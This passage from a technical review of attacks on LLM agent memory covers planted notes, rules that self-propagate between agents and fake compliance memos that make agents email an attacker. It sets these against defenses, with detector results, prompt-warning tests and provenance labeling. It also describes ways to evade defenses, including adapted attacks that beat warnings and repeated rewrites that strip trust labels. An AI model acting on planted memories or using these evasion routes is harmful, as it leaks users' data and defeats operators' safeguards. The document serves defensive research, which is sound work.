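Matsuoka describes a scenario in which such an attack reaches many agents at once. An organization uses the same agent on laptops, test servers and cloud systems, and a popular add-on or shared memory record contains a dormant rule. Months later, a routine-looking email activates the rule, and every agent with sufficient permissions deletes the repositories and backups it can reach.

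Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no publicly documented case that went through the whole sequence. Experiments do provide evidence for the separate parts. In one, a single message made OpenClaw agents write an attack into their startup file, run it after a restart and pass it to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials overall, and in a separate test the planted text survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Matsuoka warns against treating such results as proof of the full scenario, since a success rate from one experiment may not hold when the step becomes part of a longer attack.

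A harmful rule can cause large-scale harm only if it is present, survives until needed and meets its trigger. The agent must also have permission to act and something valuable within reach, and recovery must fail. Preventing any one of these conditions stops the large-scale harm, wherever the rule is stored. Scanning published models, however, blocks only one route, because an attacker can plant the rule in shared memory after release or have agents pass it to each other.

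Matsuoka illustrates the last route with invented numbers for two groups of agents. An infected agent in the first group infects on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the second. One in the second group infects 0.55 in the first and 0.45 in its own. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, since each infection leads to fewer than one new infection within the group. Together they can, because the combined growth factor is

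(1.20 + √0.97) / 2 ≈ 1.09

If the value is above one, the number of infections grows at first. The calculation shows why testing each group separately could miss the danger, but it is not an estimate for any real system.

### Which backdoor results apply to stored text

Good performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that an agent has not been compromised by either kind of attack. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoored agents performed normally without the trigger, as did the agents in *AgentPoison*. Planted memories also had little effect on unrelated requests in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. A team that tests an agent on a few standard tasks may never make the request that triggers the attack.

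Approximate triggers also work for both trained backdoors and stored text. With a rephrased *AgentPoison* trigger, the driving agent still retrieved only planted examples 66 percent of the time, down from 80 percent. This tolerance helps defenders against trained backdoors, since a scanner can succeed with an incomplete trigger, but with stored text it mostly helps the attacker, who does not have to predict the user's exact words.

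Stored attacks are easier to remove once found, because deleting a planted note and its copies works immediately and requires no retraining. The main finding of *Sleeper Agents* therefore does not apply to stored text in the same way. Finding a planted note also does not require recovering a trigger from the weights. It is harder to decide whether a readable note, such as one about a supplier's bank account, is true. Probes that detect memory injection may help with obvious attacks, using a model's internal activity as some backdoor detectors do, but they cannot check such a fact.

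There is also no evidence that clean data strengthens a planted memory, although it can strengthen poisoned training data. The ordinary chats in MemoryDojo weakened the attack, but they were on other subjects, and Clarke and colleagues found that closely matching data had the strongest effect. Correct notes on the same subject would probably weaken a planted memory further by competing with it for retrieval.

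## Filters, prompt defenses and detectors

A harness can check a planted text at any of several points between its arrival and the harm it does. For example, the false note about a supplier's bank account might this time be saved from an email and retrieved when the user asks for a payment.

| Where the check runs | What it can examine | What it lacks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| On arrival, before the model reads the email | The full original text | What the agent will save, and what the user will ask later |
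| Before a write | The proposed note, the existing notes and the current request | The later request that makes the note harmful |
| At retrieval | The note, the new request and the other retrieved notes | The original email, unless the harness kept a link to it |
| Before an action | The actual payment and the user's request | Often any sign that the account number came from an email |

An early check can examine the attacker's original wording, but the consequences have to be predicted. Waiting until the consequences are visible may leave only the agent's paraphrase of that wording to check.

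### Detectors for incoming text

Most existing detectors check content when it arrives and look for prompt injections. Dash and colleagues ran four of them on cases from MPBench. PIGuard and CommandSans are small classifiers, while DataFilter uses a language model with 8 billion parameters and PromptArmor uses one with 70 billion. The researchers also retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning. The table separates strong-signal attacks, which contain a recognizable pattern, from weak-signal ones.

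| Detector | All attacks caught | Strong signal | Weak signal | False alarms |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
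| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor was the best of the four, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as poisoned ones, which is worse than random guessing.

Retraining helped little overall, and PromptArmor got slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a false statement about a company's network looks just like a true one. PIGuard is a partial exception. Retraining raised its weak-signal rate from 18 to 47 percent, but it may have learned the style of MPBench's templates rather than features a real attacker's text would share.

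### How many alerts are real

A false alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but it applies to every harmless document, and nearly all documents are harmless. Let b be the share of documents that are poisoned, s the share of poisoned documents that the detector catches, and f its false alarm rate. The probability that an alert is real is then

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is poisoned. With PromptArmor's rates, this gives

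(0.6767 × 0.0001) / (0.6767 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0067

or about 1 real alert in 150. Put differently, 10,000 documents produce about 100 false alarms and a two-thirds chance of catching the one attack. For the retrained PIGuard, with its higher false alarm rate, only about 1 alert in 1,100 would be real.

The 1 percent false alarm rate is uncertain. PromptArmor's published percentages match a test on 300 attacks and 300 harmless texts. If that was the test, the rate is based on three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. At the lower rate, 1 alert in 30 would be real, and at the higher rate, 1 in 430.

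The share of poisoned documents matters even more. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found hidden attacks in one of every 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, only about 1 in 49,000 alerts from a detector like PromptArmor would be real. A person who reviewed those alerts would soon stop reading them carefully. A harness that discarded every flagged text would lose 1 percent of the legitimate ones, which for an email assistant might include an invoice. Letting the agent read a flagged text but save nothing from it would be less disruptive.

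A much better detector may already exist for obvious attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues had open-weight models scan documents for planted instructions and report where each one began and ended, so that a harness could remove only those passages. Gemma-4-26B flagged at least 99.9 percent of the poisoned documents with no false alarms. It located the planted passage in 95.5 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the document set. The smallest model tested, from the same family, located it in 34 to 47 percent.

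These attacks were easier to find than MPBench's. They came from 20 fixed templates, all with some form of explicit instruction, and the researchers inserted each one at a random point in a document about something else. They had not adapted any of the templates to evade the scanner. Even zero false alarms on 900 harmless documents would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent. At that rate, if 1 document in 10,000 were poisoned, only about 1 alert in 30 would be real.

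### Warnings in the prompt

A harness can also leave the decision to the model and warn it about outside text. This requires no separate detector, and it works at the moment when the model decides what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defenses of this kind:

- a short warning at the end of the system prompt, with a rule not to save anything from outside content unless the user confirms it
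- an optimized warning, which a search program developed by having a language model study each failure and propose a better version
- markers around each document that label it as untrusted, followed by a reminder
- the short warning and the markers together

They first used the attack template from their main tests. Then they reran the automated search that had produced it, this time with the defense on, so that the attack could adapt. The table shows write rates for behavior memories, as a share of 500 attempts, before and after the attack adapted.

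| Model | No defense | Short warning | Optimized warning | Markers | Short warning and markers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
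| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

The optimized warning nearly stopped the original attack on all six models. An adapted version of the attack raised the write rate on Kimi K2.6 from 6.2 to 64.6 percent, and the rate for memories about agent actions from 2.5 to 37.5 percent. Kimi K2.5 was one of the two test models used in the search for the warning, so unfamiliarity with the Kimi family can't explain the failure.

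The paper gives two adapted rates for DeepSeek, 21.8 percent in its text and 25.2 percent in its table. They differ by 17 cases out of 500, and either is a large increase from two cases.

Markers alone worked well on Kimi but let through most attacks on DeepSeek and GPT-5.4. For every model except DeepSeek, at least one of the four defenses kept the write rate at or below 3.4 percent against both attacks. A developer could therefore test several warnings and choose the best one for a given model, but would have to test again after every model change. Choosing a warning by its test results also overstates how well it would work against a new attack.

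An attacker who could test on the victim's own model could probably do better than these numbers. In several cells, the adapted attack did worse than the original, most likely because the search tuned it on GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model than the victim's.

The warnings seem to interfere little with normal saving, though the test was easy. The researchers made 840 direct requests to remember something, under either the short or the optimized warning. All but one led to a write, and 95 percent of the saved notes matched the request. The researchers ran no comparison without a defense, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary errors. None of the requests involved a document, so the test would not show whether an agent that normally learns a project's conventions by reading its files would save much less under such a warning.

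### Probes of the model's internal activity

A planted instruction also detectably changes the model's internal activity as the model reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take this activity as input, to tell poisoned documents from clean ones. They needed only 125 documents, each in one clean and two poisoned versions.

The results are AUROC values, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best probes that used a single layer of the model scored between 0.93 and 0.99, and the position of the planted text in the document made almost no difference.

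A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can catch far fewer than 95 percent of attacks. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents followed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch half of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. With an AUROC of 0.99, it would catch 83 percent at the same false alarm rate. Those rates are in the same range as PromptArmor's, so the arithmetic about real and false alerts applies to probes too.

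Probes did not transfer directly from one model to another. When the researchers described both models' activity by its main directions of variation, a probe trained on one model scored 0.48 to 0.54 on the other, about the same as guessing. After they rotated one model's activity to match the other's as closely as possible, the scores rose to 0.74 to 0.85 for nearly all pairs. Comparable probes trained on the target model itself scored 0.77 to 0.88.

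This suggests that different models represent the attack in partly similar ways, but the rotation saves a defender little work. Finding it requires running the same documents through both models, and anyone who can do that could train a new probe instead. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have. The six probed models were all open-weight, and none of them were among the six in the main attack tests.

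The probes detect the presence of an attack, whether or not it succeeds. In a small test, GPT-OSS-20B saved none of the planted memories, yet its probes scored up to 0.99. These signals are useful as an early warning, but a harness that reacted to every one would interrupt the agent even when the planted text would not have affected its behavior.

### Six defenses against one attack

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) followed an attack over four sessions and placed defenses at different points in it. The simulated agent can search a company's documents, save and recall facts, and send email. One document is a fake compliance memo saying that all outgoing email must be copied to an outside auditor, whose address belongs to the attacker. Another document repeats the address.

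In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the last session, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the attacker in any session.

The comparison tested nine open-weight models with no defense and with each of six defenses separately. Each model had 40 runs with the attack and 40 without it under each of these seven conditions, for a total of 5,040 runs. The table shows the share of attack runs that succeeded. The last column excludes two models whose results did not reproduce later.

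| Defense | Where it acts | All nine models | Seven models |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | – | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Minimiser: drops irrelevant parts of the request | User's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Sanitiser: looks for attack patterns | User's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| RAG Sanitiser: the same classifier, applied to search results | Retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| RAG LLM Judge: a small language model judges each result | Retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
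| Prompt Hardening: four security rules | System prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| Memory Sandbox: removes the tool that recalls facts | Tools | 11.1% | 0% |

The first four defenses had no effect. Minimiser and Sanitiser check only what the user types, so the memo never passed through them, and a better classifier in the same place would have failed too. RAG Sanitiser and RAG LLM Judge each received the memo but let it through in all 360 attack runs. RAG Sanitiser's classifier was trained on only 60 examples, and the judge model had 1.5 billion parameters.

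Weak detectors probably caused the failure at retrieval. In a follow-up, a 7-billion-parameter judge also missed the memo every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in 50 of 50 trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless compliance documents. These three models judged the same memo repeatedly, outside the agent, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle other attacks.

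Prompt Hardening seems to help a little, but the whole improvement comes from one model, Qwen-3.5-122B, whose attack success rate fell from 100 percent to zero. On a freshly started machine, that model was no longer vulnerable even without a defense, so the change can't be attributed to the rules. A more specific rule worked better on one of two OpenAI models that Leong tested separately. With an added instruction not to act on any email rules retrieved from memory, GPT-5.1 sent nothing to the attacker in 50 runs, but GPT-4.1-mini still sent data to the attacker in all 50. As in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, whether a warning works depends heavily on the model.

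Memory Sandbox stopped the attack on eight of nine models. It let the agent list the names of its stored facts but not read their contents. The ninth model, QwQ-32B, sent the email in all 40 runs with the sandbox, although it had never sent it without a defense. That reversal did not reproduce, but it revealed that the sandbox left the memo in the document collection, where an agent that could no longer recall the rule could search for it again.

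The attack also worked this way on other models. With the recall tool removed, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 on gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 on GLM-5. On GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 74 of 99 runs, always after a new document search. When Leong also removed the search tool, neither GPT-5.1 nor GPT-4.1-mini sent anything to the attacker in 905 runs combined. A bug had damaged what the agent saved in these runs on the OpenAI models, but the explanation still holds because the successful attacks got the rule from the document search. The corrected version of the paper withdraws an earlier claim that the sandbox made attacks more likely on these two models.

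### What the comparison leaves open

In runs without an attack, the agent always attempted its normal task, whichever defense was used. But that task was to write an email, which requires no memory, so it didn't test the main drawback of Memory Sandbox, which is that an agent without recall can't use anything it has learned about the user. The sandbox also stopped Qwen-2.5-72B from attempting the email in all 40 attack runs, because the list of stored facts referred it to the missing recall tool. The study did not measure delays or the price of running a judge on every document.

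Leong's experiment provides less evidence than its 5,040 runs suggest. Nearly every model gave the same result in all 40 repetitions of a condition, so the effective sample size is closer to nine, the number of models, than to 5,040. Leong also chose models that had already proved vulnerable, and six of the nine belong to the Qwen family.

Leong also tested a filter that keeps the recall tool but removes any email address from recalled facts unless the address appears in the user's current message. It cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to zero on the three models with interpretable results. The filter searches for fixed patterns, so an attacker could evade it by disguising the address. It also does not cover the document search.

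A check before the action might instead flag suspicious sequences of calls, such as an agent reading its memory and then sending an email. But legitimate work often follows the same sequence, for example when a user asks for an email based on saved notes, so the sequence alone is not enough to identify an attack. Leong reports that in related experiments such a detector raised false alarms in 24.7 to 57.6 percent of harmless cases, depending on the model.

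Some apparent resistance came from the wording of the final request. In another test, GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's rule in all 40 runs but never emailed the attacker. However, the user had asked only for a draft and had provided nothing to report. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs. If tested only with the first request, even a defense that had no effect would have appeared to stop every email to the attacker.

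The same follow-up included GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes saved the memo as a rule and sometimes as a warning or a claim to verify. The attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 runs with a plain rule in memory and in none of the other 23. Only eight of those 23 runs had a cautious note, and the other 15 had no note of the address, so the evidence on cautious notes is limited. The results still suggest that a check before the agent writes to memory could help by changing how the agent records a claim, even when there are no grounds to reject it.

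### Records that become harmful later

None of Leong's six defenses checked a note before the agent saved it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested several that do, using 1,227 attack cases at three levels of difficulty:

- At level 1, a single record is harmful by itself. For example, it states that a company's production system has moved to an address that belongs to the attacker.
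- At level 2, several records are harmful only in combination. One states that the company has two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives the new one's address. An agent that retrieves all three and wants the faster environment will deploy to the attacker.
- At level 3, a record has no effect until a condition applies. An example is a rule to send a hidden copy of the monthly financial report to an outside address.

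The tests covered ten models and three memory designs. The table includes six of the twelve defenses. It shows how often attacks produced the attacker's intended answer and how often answers were correct when there was no attack.

| Defense | Harmful alone | Harmful together | Harmful under a condition | Correct without attack |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before each write | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
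| Language model judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Retrieval that favors reliable sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Combination of several checks | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped almost 90% of the attacks that used a single harmful record, but only slightly more than half of those that used several. A statement that a company has two environments is harmless on its own, so a filter that checks one record at a time has no basis for rejecting it. Comparing new records with older ones doesn't necessarily help, because the fragments of an attack don't contradict anything. Rejecting every record that might be part of an attack would also block ordinary notes about servers and addresses.

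Gao and colleagues measured how much the fragments depend on one another by removing them and comparing the agent's answers. Let Δᵢ be the change in the answer when record i is missing, and Δᵢⱼ the change when records i and j are both missing. Their interaction is

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

If the two records act independently, the changes from removing each one add up to the change from removing both, and Ω is 0. If the attack needs both records, removing either one or both restores the correct answer. Each of these changes is 1, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Two copies of the same false claim would give −1, because removing only one leaves the other in place. The average for the combined attacks was 0.18, so the fragments depended on one another, though far from completely.

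This dependence also gives the defender another chance to stop the attack, which fails if the search returns only some of the fragments. With write-time defenses in place, 39 percent of the combined attacks were stored but never retrieved in full. That is probably why favoring reliable sources at retrieval worked better against them than any other single defense. However, the agents retrieved only three records per request. A system that retrieved more would probably retrieve all the fragments more often, and once they were all in the context window, they led to the attacker's answer 84 percent of the time.

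When a record has a condition, the harm comes after the record is written. Gao and colleagues confirmed that such records influenced the agent's answers much more when the condition applied than when it did not. They describe this as a structural blind spot of write-time filters.

The results show this blind spot less clearly for attacks with a condition than for combined records. The language model that judged each write reduced attacks with a condition by 75 percent, slightly more than the 73 percent for records that were harmful alone. An instruction to secretly send copies of financial reports to a stranger is suspicious whatever condition triggers it, so a capable judge can recognize it when it is written. The blind spot exists only when the condition itself makes an innocent record harmful, such as when an agent later applies a correct rule for a test system to the live one.

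The combination of checks did best. Attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time overall, compared with 62.6 percent without a defense, and the share of correct answers barely fell. That share can understate the harm from wrongly rejecting notes, since a rejected note affects it only if the test question needed that note. The tests also used the same attack texts against every defense, and the optimized warning on Kimi K2.6 looked similarly strong until the attack was adapted to it.

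## Provenance tracking

Provenance is a record of where a piece of stored content came from and what other content went into it. A filter can't tell a false bank account number from a real one by reading it, but a number from a stranger's email deserves less trust than one the user typed. A harness can use provenance to limit what a note may influence without deciding whether the note is true.

### What the record contains

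For a note about a supplier's bank account, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is good for |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Source | An email from an outside address | Deciding how far to trust the content |
| Author | The agent | Separating whoever wrote the note from whoever supplied the information |
| Time and session | March 3, session 12 | Finding other notes from the same session |
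| Parent entries | The email and an older note about the supplier | Passing distrust of the email on to the note |
| Later changes | Merged with another note on March 9 | Tracing the number back through each rewrite |

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* requires that each entry's chain of parents lead back to the original write, through every summary and merge. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes also recording how the agent later used an entry and whether newer evidence contradicts it.

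A harness can rank a doubtful note below notes from the user, or quarantine it so that a person can inspect it but the agent can't load it. A milder option than quarantine is for the harness to let the agent read the note but block any payment that depends on it, so the agent can still answer questions about what the supplier's email said.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a study in which plain false statements got past content screening. Ranking untrusted sources lower restored some accuracy, but it could also push out correct information from those sources.

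Memorix, the memory system by Zhang and colleagues, records which version of each file an agent receives. It stores each version under a hash, a short code computed from the contents, so a new version never overwrites an old one. It then combines selected versions into a folder with its own identifier, which a run can save. After a bad deployment, a developer could use the identifier to recover the exact text available to the agent, even if the files had changed since. However, the identifier covers the whole folder, so it does not show which files the agent opened.

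By default, Memorix also ranks files by type rather than source. When files conflict, rules take priority over documents, and documents over records of earlier conversations. An attacker's rules file would therefore override a legitimate document. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for replay and correct versions, and none of their five evaluation questions concerns an attacker.

### What a signature proves

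A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved some data and that the data has not changed since. Git by itself accepts any author name, which let the Miasma worm commit under the names of real maintainers. A project that requires signed commits can reject these forged commits, unless the attacker has a maintainer's key. Signing memory entries would similarly reveal when a program has edited an agent's memory file on disk, as long as the program can't use the agent's key.

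A genuine signature does not show that the content is safe. In the cache attack on Cline that Khan described, a malicious package would still carry a valid signature if the release job signed its packages. A skill's signature identifies its publisher, but the publisher may have copied a harmful step from a poisoned document. Signatures and hashes help only if the harness checks them against what it downloads, and several coding agents failed to do this for pinned plugins.

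In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested this limit on memory entries. One of their defenses signed every entry and kept a log that reveals later changes. It stopped a scripted attack whose author had no registered key, but not two attacks in which the agent itself signed the entry. In one of these, the agent summarized an outside document, so the signature correctly identified the agent as the author of a harmful note. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes the same point about tamper-evident formats, which can show that an entry has changed but not that it is harmful.

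### Labels that follow the content

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and uses a fixed rule to label anything a program derives from it. If a model produces a text y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, the rule for trust is

trust(y) = min(trust(x₁), ..., trust(xₙ))

Model output is treated as untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, because there is no general way to tell which inputs influenced the model. A summary of nine user messages and one untrusted web page is therefore untrusted. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends this rule to files. Any file an agent writes after reading untrusted text also becomes untrusted, and the model cannot remove the untrusted label from its own output.

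Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, applied provenance tracking to agents. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both keep untrusted data away from the model that plans the tool calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES does this. The planner sees only a variable name in place of an untrusted email, and it can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If the planner needs to know whether the email mentions a deadline, a second model without tools can read the email and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instruction. A policy check then uses the data's labels to allow or block each consequential call.

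With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 percent more with o1. Practical attacks still worked when the policy checks were off, so the labels alone gave no protection.

Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo result covers a fixed set of attacks. The check ignores wording, so rewording an attack should not help much, and an adaptive attacker would look for a wrong label or a policy that allows too much. The same reasoning applies to CaMeL. The larger gap for stored attacks is that a label in a running program disappears when the session ends, unless the harness saves it with the memory.

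### One line from a README

Suppose the README of an outside library falsely lists an attacker's address as the place to send new releases. The agent reads the file in session 1, and the user asks for a deployment in session 6.

| Step | Text or action | Usual record | Record with labels |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Session 1: the agent reads the README | "Releases go to server X" | Output of the file-reading tool | Outside source, untrusted |
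| Session 1: compaction | A summary of the work, including server X | Summary by the model | Derived from the README and the user's messages, untrusted |
| Session 1: the agent saves a note | "We deploy to server X" | Note by the agent | Derived from the summary, untrusted |
| Sessions 2 to 5: the agent merges notes | "Run the tests, then deploy to server X" | Note by the agent, recently updated | Derived from the user's rule about tests and an untrusted note, untrusted |
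| Session 6: the agent prepares the deployment | A command that sends the release to server X | Based on the user's request and the agent's own note | The address comes from the README, so the harness asks the user |

The usual provenance record loses the source of a claim when the model compacts its context. The model returns the summary as ordinary text, and the harness saves it as the model's own work. The summary also rewords the attacker's claim, so it now reads like the team's normal practice.

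*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model mislabels the source of what an agent has read when it summarizes that material for memory. In one test with a small Qwen model, 95 of 96 summaries presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. Only eight of the 96 attacks led to the harmful action. A test that counted only harmful actions would have missed most of the mislabeled memories, which a later request or another model might still act on.

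Adding readable source notes to summaries did not stop the agent from taking the harmful action. In a set of 30 attacks, summaries with these notes led to the harmful action 29 times, compared with 26 times for the same model's ordinary summaries. Filtering the ordinary summaries for signs of their source still resulted in 26 harmful actions, because the summaries no longer recorded where their content came from. The harness has to keep the source label outside the text and check it before the agent acts.

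### Carrying labels into later sessions

Xu and colleagues built PPMF, a system that does this. It gives each memory one of six trust levels, from "unknown" to "system", which the model cannot change. Before a tool call, PPMF finds the memories that support each important argument, such as the server address, and uses the lowest trust level among them. An outside source is enough for reading a page, but purchases, emails and password changes require confirmation from the user.

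PPMF blocked every attack in the reported tests and allowed nearly all the confirmed legitimate actions. The test design made this result likely, because every legitimate high-risk action had a user confirmation and no attack did. The tests show that the gate follows its rule, but they do not measure how often it would interrupt ordinary work in which users confirm little in advance. One test set is called "adaptive" but consists of fixed templates, so the results do not cover an attacker who responds to the defense.

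The protection also depends on correct records. When 20 percent of the source fields were missing, PPMF treated the affected memories as untrusted. No attack succeeded, but legitimate actions succeeded only 81.4 percent of the time. When 10 percent of the confirmations were forged, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system, adds a list of parents to each signed entry. Each parent has a weight from 0 to 1 that estimates how much it influenced the new text, and the new entry inherits a parent's label only if that parent's weight is above a threshold. In a two-session test with GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent carried out the harmful action in five of 20 trials without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage. The simplest version gives every parent a weight of 1. A more selective version has a second model estimate the weights, which adds a model call to each write.

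Repeated rewriting can defeat the selective version. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gives a weight of 0.9 to the first rewrite and multiplies it by 0.7 for each further one. After five rewrites the weights are

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. MemLineage then treats the note as trusted by default. If the agent in the README example rewrote its note five times, the deployment would go ahead without a question.

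This was one of three attacks that Ouyang and Hou designed with full knowledge of MemLineage. The others left out the untrusted parent or lowered its weight by mixing in trusted text. All three worked at the default settings but failed at stricter ones. One of the stricter settings also blocked a legitimate email based on a note the user had saved directly. Each attack was a single scripted case, so the tests show where the design can fail but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

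*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditor that uses saved provenance labels to investigate what an agent has already done. NeuroTaint stores the label with a note and restores the label when a later session retrieves the note. It then compares the note's meaning with the agent's action. If they don't match, it tests whether the agent would have made the same decision without the suspicious source. This can catch a README that changed which tool the agent chose, even when none of the README's words appear in the command.

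On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of the real flows, and 92.1 percent of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. But Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, and FIDES is designed to block actions, not explain them afterwards. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, so the scores do not measure performance against an attacker who adapts to the auditor.

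### How fast labels spread

A strict rule can end up marking almost everything as untrusted. Suppose that each session has a 20 percent chance of reading untrusted text, that all sessions share one memory store, and that one such session marks the whole store. After n sessions, the chance that the store is marked is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

| Sessions | Stores marked untrusted |
| :- | :- |
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
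| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

If the harness then blocks every consequential action that relies on the store, most agents become nearly useless within two weeks of daily work. If it asks the user instead, it will have to ask about almost every such action.

Labeling each note separately slows this down but doesn't stop it, because the notes meet again in the context window. Suppose a fifth of the notes are marked, and a new session loads five of them at random. The session also has its own 20 percent chance of reading untrusted text. The chance that its new notes will be marked is

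1 − 0.8 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74

The share of marked notes therefore rises even if the agent reads no more outside text than before.

LinEra, a system described in the survey on long-term memory security, records everything in the model's context when the model writes a memory, and deletes the memory if any of those sources is deleted. An untrusted label would spread along the same recorded links. Measurements of LinEra suggest that the amount of conversation the model processes at once strongly affects how many memories a deletion removes. Deleting 1 percent of conversation turns erased 73.0 percent of the derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8 percent when it worked on four turns at a time. The lower figure is close to the 3.9 percent expected if each memory depended on four turns (1 − 0.99⁴). The higher figure would be expected if each memory depended on about 130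 turns.

### Finer labels

Besides using smaller summaries, a system can make labels more precise by working out which inputs influenced the output. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that removed 50.0 percent of the unnecessary labels on an agent running Qwen3-8B, with a miss rate of 3.9 percent per episode, where a miss means dropping a label that should have stayed. The method let no attack call through a policy on untrusted data. But the researchers set its threshold on episodes similar to the test episodes, and an adaptive attacker could deliberately produce unusual ones.

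*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes soft labels, which estimate how much information an output carries from each source. They have the same problem as MemLineage's weights, because someone has to choose the threshold below which influence is ignored.

Checking each argument separately avoids some unnecessary blocking. A label on the whole context window blocks an agent from paying a bill if the window contains an untrusted note, even if the account number comes from a trusted bill. Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 sensitive actions with mixed sources. Labeling the whole window allowed none of the actions, while checking each argument allowed nine and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. In some of the nine cases, MemLineage replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted source.

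Developers can also divide work among agents so that only a few have sensitive tools. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) reports that this reduced the spread of labels in simulated groups of agents that pass data to each other. When four of 20 tool calls introduced a label, routing data through a central agent raised the share of labeled calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. The labels in these simulations mark sensitive data, but labels marking untrusted data would spread by the same rule.

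Direct links between all agents are harder to monitor because their number grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Gregory and colleagues conclude that better design can't stop labels from spreading without some way to remove them. Their simulation includes no language model or attacker, so it tests the overhead labels add, but not their security.

### Approval by the user

Endorsement lets a user or administrator accept a piece of untrusted data for a stated purpose. In the README example, the user could approve server X for this deployment without approving anything else in the file. PPMF ties each confirmation to a specific target and kind of action. It takes confirmations from the user interface, so a note containing the words "user confirmed" gains no trust.

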